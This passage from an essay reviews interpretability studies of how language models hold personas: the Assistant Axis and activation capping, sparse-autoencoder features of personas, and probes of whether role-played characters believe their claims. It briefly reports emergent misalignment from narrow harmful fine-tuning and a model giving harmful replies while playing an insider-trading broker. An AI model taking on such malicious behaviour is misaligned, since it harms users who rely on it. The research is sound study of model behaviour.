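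Golden Gate Claude therefore shows that making one internal pattern too strong is enough to cause scope errors, but it doesn't show that prompts cause them in the same way. A prompted model may instead fail to reduce a trait when the question doesn't call for it. If so, Isla's seafaring would have the right strength in a reply about latitude but would stay that strong when a student asked about a train.

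### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, examines where whole characters lie in relation to the assistant, which a single trait vector doesn't show. It maps 275 roles, including editors, gamers, oracles and ghosts, in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 replies by asking 240 questions under each of five system prompts. A judge model sorted the replies by whether the tested model played the role fully, somewhat or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these averages differ most.

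The main direction was very similar in all three models, with roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end and bard, ghost and leviathan at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end. It was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average activation of the fully played roles.

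Because the default assistant lies close to one edge, nearly every role prompt moves the model in the same general direction, but the distance depends on the role. A consultant stays close to the assistant, while a ghost ends up far away. Models often kept their usual identity in the closer roles. For example, Qwen said that Alibaba had developed it while it was playing an economist. Isla's description may pull the model both toward the assistant and away from it, since "tutor" was among the five roles nearest the assistant's end of the main direction in Llama, and "pirate" was among the five least like the assistant in Qwen.

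The distance also changes during a conversation. In conversations with no assigned role, the content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. In one conversation with an assigned role, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back to its normal range. A practical question may therefore weaken a persona without any instruction to do so.

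When the researchers steered Llama and Gemma strongly away from the assistant end of the axis, the models began to write mystical, poetic prose, whatever role the prompt had assigned. Part of what looks like an exaggerated trait may therefore be a general theatrical style that appears when a model leaves its default persona. This might explain why a simulated supermarket owner discussed tyres in literary language, although the steering was far stronger than any shift a prompt is likely to cause.

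The axis is some evidence for the persona selection model. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The direction therefore seems to exist before post-training makes the assistant the model's default. But the researchers chose the roles, and the directions they found explained only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. All three models are also much less capable than frontier models.

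Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the movement. Their method, activation capping, changes the activations *h* only when their position on the axis *v* falls below a limit *τ*:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

If the limit is 1 and the position is −3, capping adds 4 to bring it back to 1. If the position is already 2, capping changes nothing. Capping cut harmful replies to prompts that assign dangerous personas by nearly 60% without reducing performance on the chosen benchmarks. Qwen still played the broker but suggested legal alternatives. A similar limit on one trait might reduce overexpression without constantly pushing against the trait, but the study didn't test this.

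### What a persona adds to the assistant

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for the separate parts of a persona. They gave Gemma 3 4B four identities: a janitor in a CD shop, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy. They compared these with the default assistant and with characters in stories the model wrote. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that are easier to interpret, to see which features were active for each speaker.

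The assigned personas kept many of the assistant's features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog. Another, linked to being an artificial system, was active in 47 to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. In the middle and later layers, the personas gained features for tone and subject matter. The janitor's included "gritty" and "hard work", and Poppy's included "childlike". Strengthening a subject feature added related objects and qualities to the text, much as Isla's replies might mention boats repeatedly.

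Features linked to vivid, immersive writing also separated the personas from the assistant. One was active in 4.3% of the assistant's samples, 45% of the teacher's and at least 97.5% of the other personas' samples. Strengthening this feature added literary flourishes and mannerisms, while weakening it made the model sound like an assistant trying to portray a character. The feature is a plausible source of theatrical excess, and it would affect a dog or robot persona more than a teacher persona.

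These figures are weaker evidence for a shared core than they appear. Every user message in the role-play and assistant samples expressed an emotion, so any speaker replying had a reason to acknowledge the user's feelings. The story characters lacked the assistant's features, but they had no user to comfort. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, but both models are small.

### Whether the character's beliefs go deeper

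A character with an integrated identity should have beliefs as well as a voice. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with historical figures, whose mistaken beliefs are fairly well known. A model told to be Charles Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. It should also accept that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether, as people did at the time, but reject the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so any difference in how the model treats them should reflect Darwin's views rather than the facts.

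The researchers used 15 personas, with 120 statements of each kind per persona. To measure what a model represents as true, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled its scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also had the model assert a claim in character, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended the claim. In a third test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

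System prompts made Llama 3.3 70B give the character's identity every time, but they barely changed what the probe classified as true. Fine-tuning on 300 of the character's answers had a similarly small effect. The table compares that fine-tuning with two deeper kinds of training. One, Open Character Training, teaches the model from a short statement of the character's outlook and from self-descriptions written in character. The other trains the model on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, which leads to broadly malicious behaviour known as emergent misalignment.

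| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so only the first two rows compare like with like.

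The fine-tuned Darwin often backed down when challenged but stayed in character. In an exchange published by Sturgeon and colleagues, he asserts that the aether carries light, then, when challenged, replies "I confess I am no physicist". Modesty could explain that reply but not the overall pattern, in which the fine-tuned characters defended 65% of claims that were both true and accepted in their time, compared with 14% of the mistaken ones. A person who believed both kinds of claim should have defended them about equally. The model's modern knowledge evidently still affected which claims the characters defended.

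The personas did have some internal effect. Relative to their scores without the persona, false claims that a character would accept consistently scored higher than similar claims he would reject. But the probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to belief. Many outdated theories sound plausible, and the characters' mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, of which only 0.05 came from the training.

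This is evidence that prompted personas can have a convincing voice without matching beliefs, but it doesn't show that the same is true of Isla. Darwin's beliefs contradict facts the model has learned well, whereas nothing it has learned contradicts a tutor's regard for first principles, so the model has less to override.

### Observations that would favour one account

Finding a direction for a trait doesn't show what kind of identity the model has. Researchers could compute a vector for Isla whether the model held an integrated picture of her that shaped her judgments, only linked her name to cues such as "Ahoy!", or only changed her style. In each case, her replies would differ from those of other characters, and subtracting the averages would capture that difference. Even if adding the vector changes the output, it might change only the vocabulary.

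The available results support a mixture of explanations. Personas add features for tone and subject matter while leaving much of the model's default state unchanged, and prompted characters seldom defend mistaken beliefs. But removing the persona at decision points changes some choices, so style can't fully explain the persona's effects. Experiments on Isla could help separate these explanations.

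| Experiment | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Present the same facts about Isla as a staff record and as the opening of a comic novel | Far more "Ahoy!" after the novel would favour the text-continuation account |
| Give the description to a base model and to the chat model trained from it | Excess that appears only in the chat model, alongside the assistant's habits, would favour the persona selection model |
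| Measure the seafaring direction during replies to the train question | Readings that rise and fall with the amount of seafaring in each reply would favour the trait-strength account |
| Replace "ten years at sea" with "ten years as a night nurse", then ask for advice on studying late | Different advice, with no mention of either job, would favour an integrated identity |

In the third experiment, the readings would rise with nautical words even if the direction only tracked words the model had already written. To rule this out, researchers would need to take the reading before the first word of the reply and see whether it predicted how many nautical words followed. They could then slightly reduce the model's activation along the direction during the train question, and check whether "Ahoy!" disappeared and whether Isla could still explain how sailors found their latitude with the same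 reduction in place.
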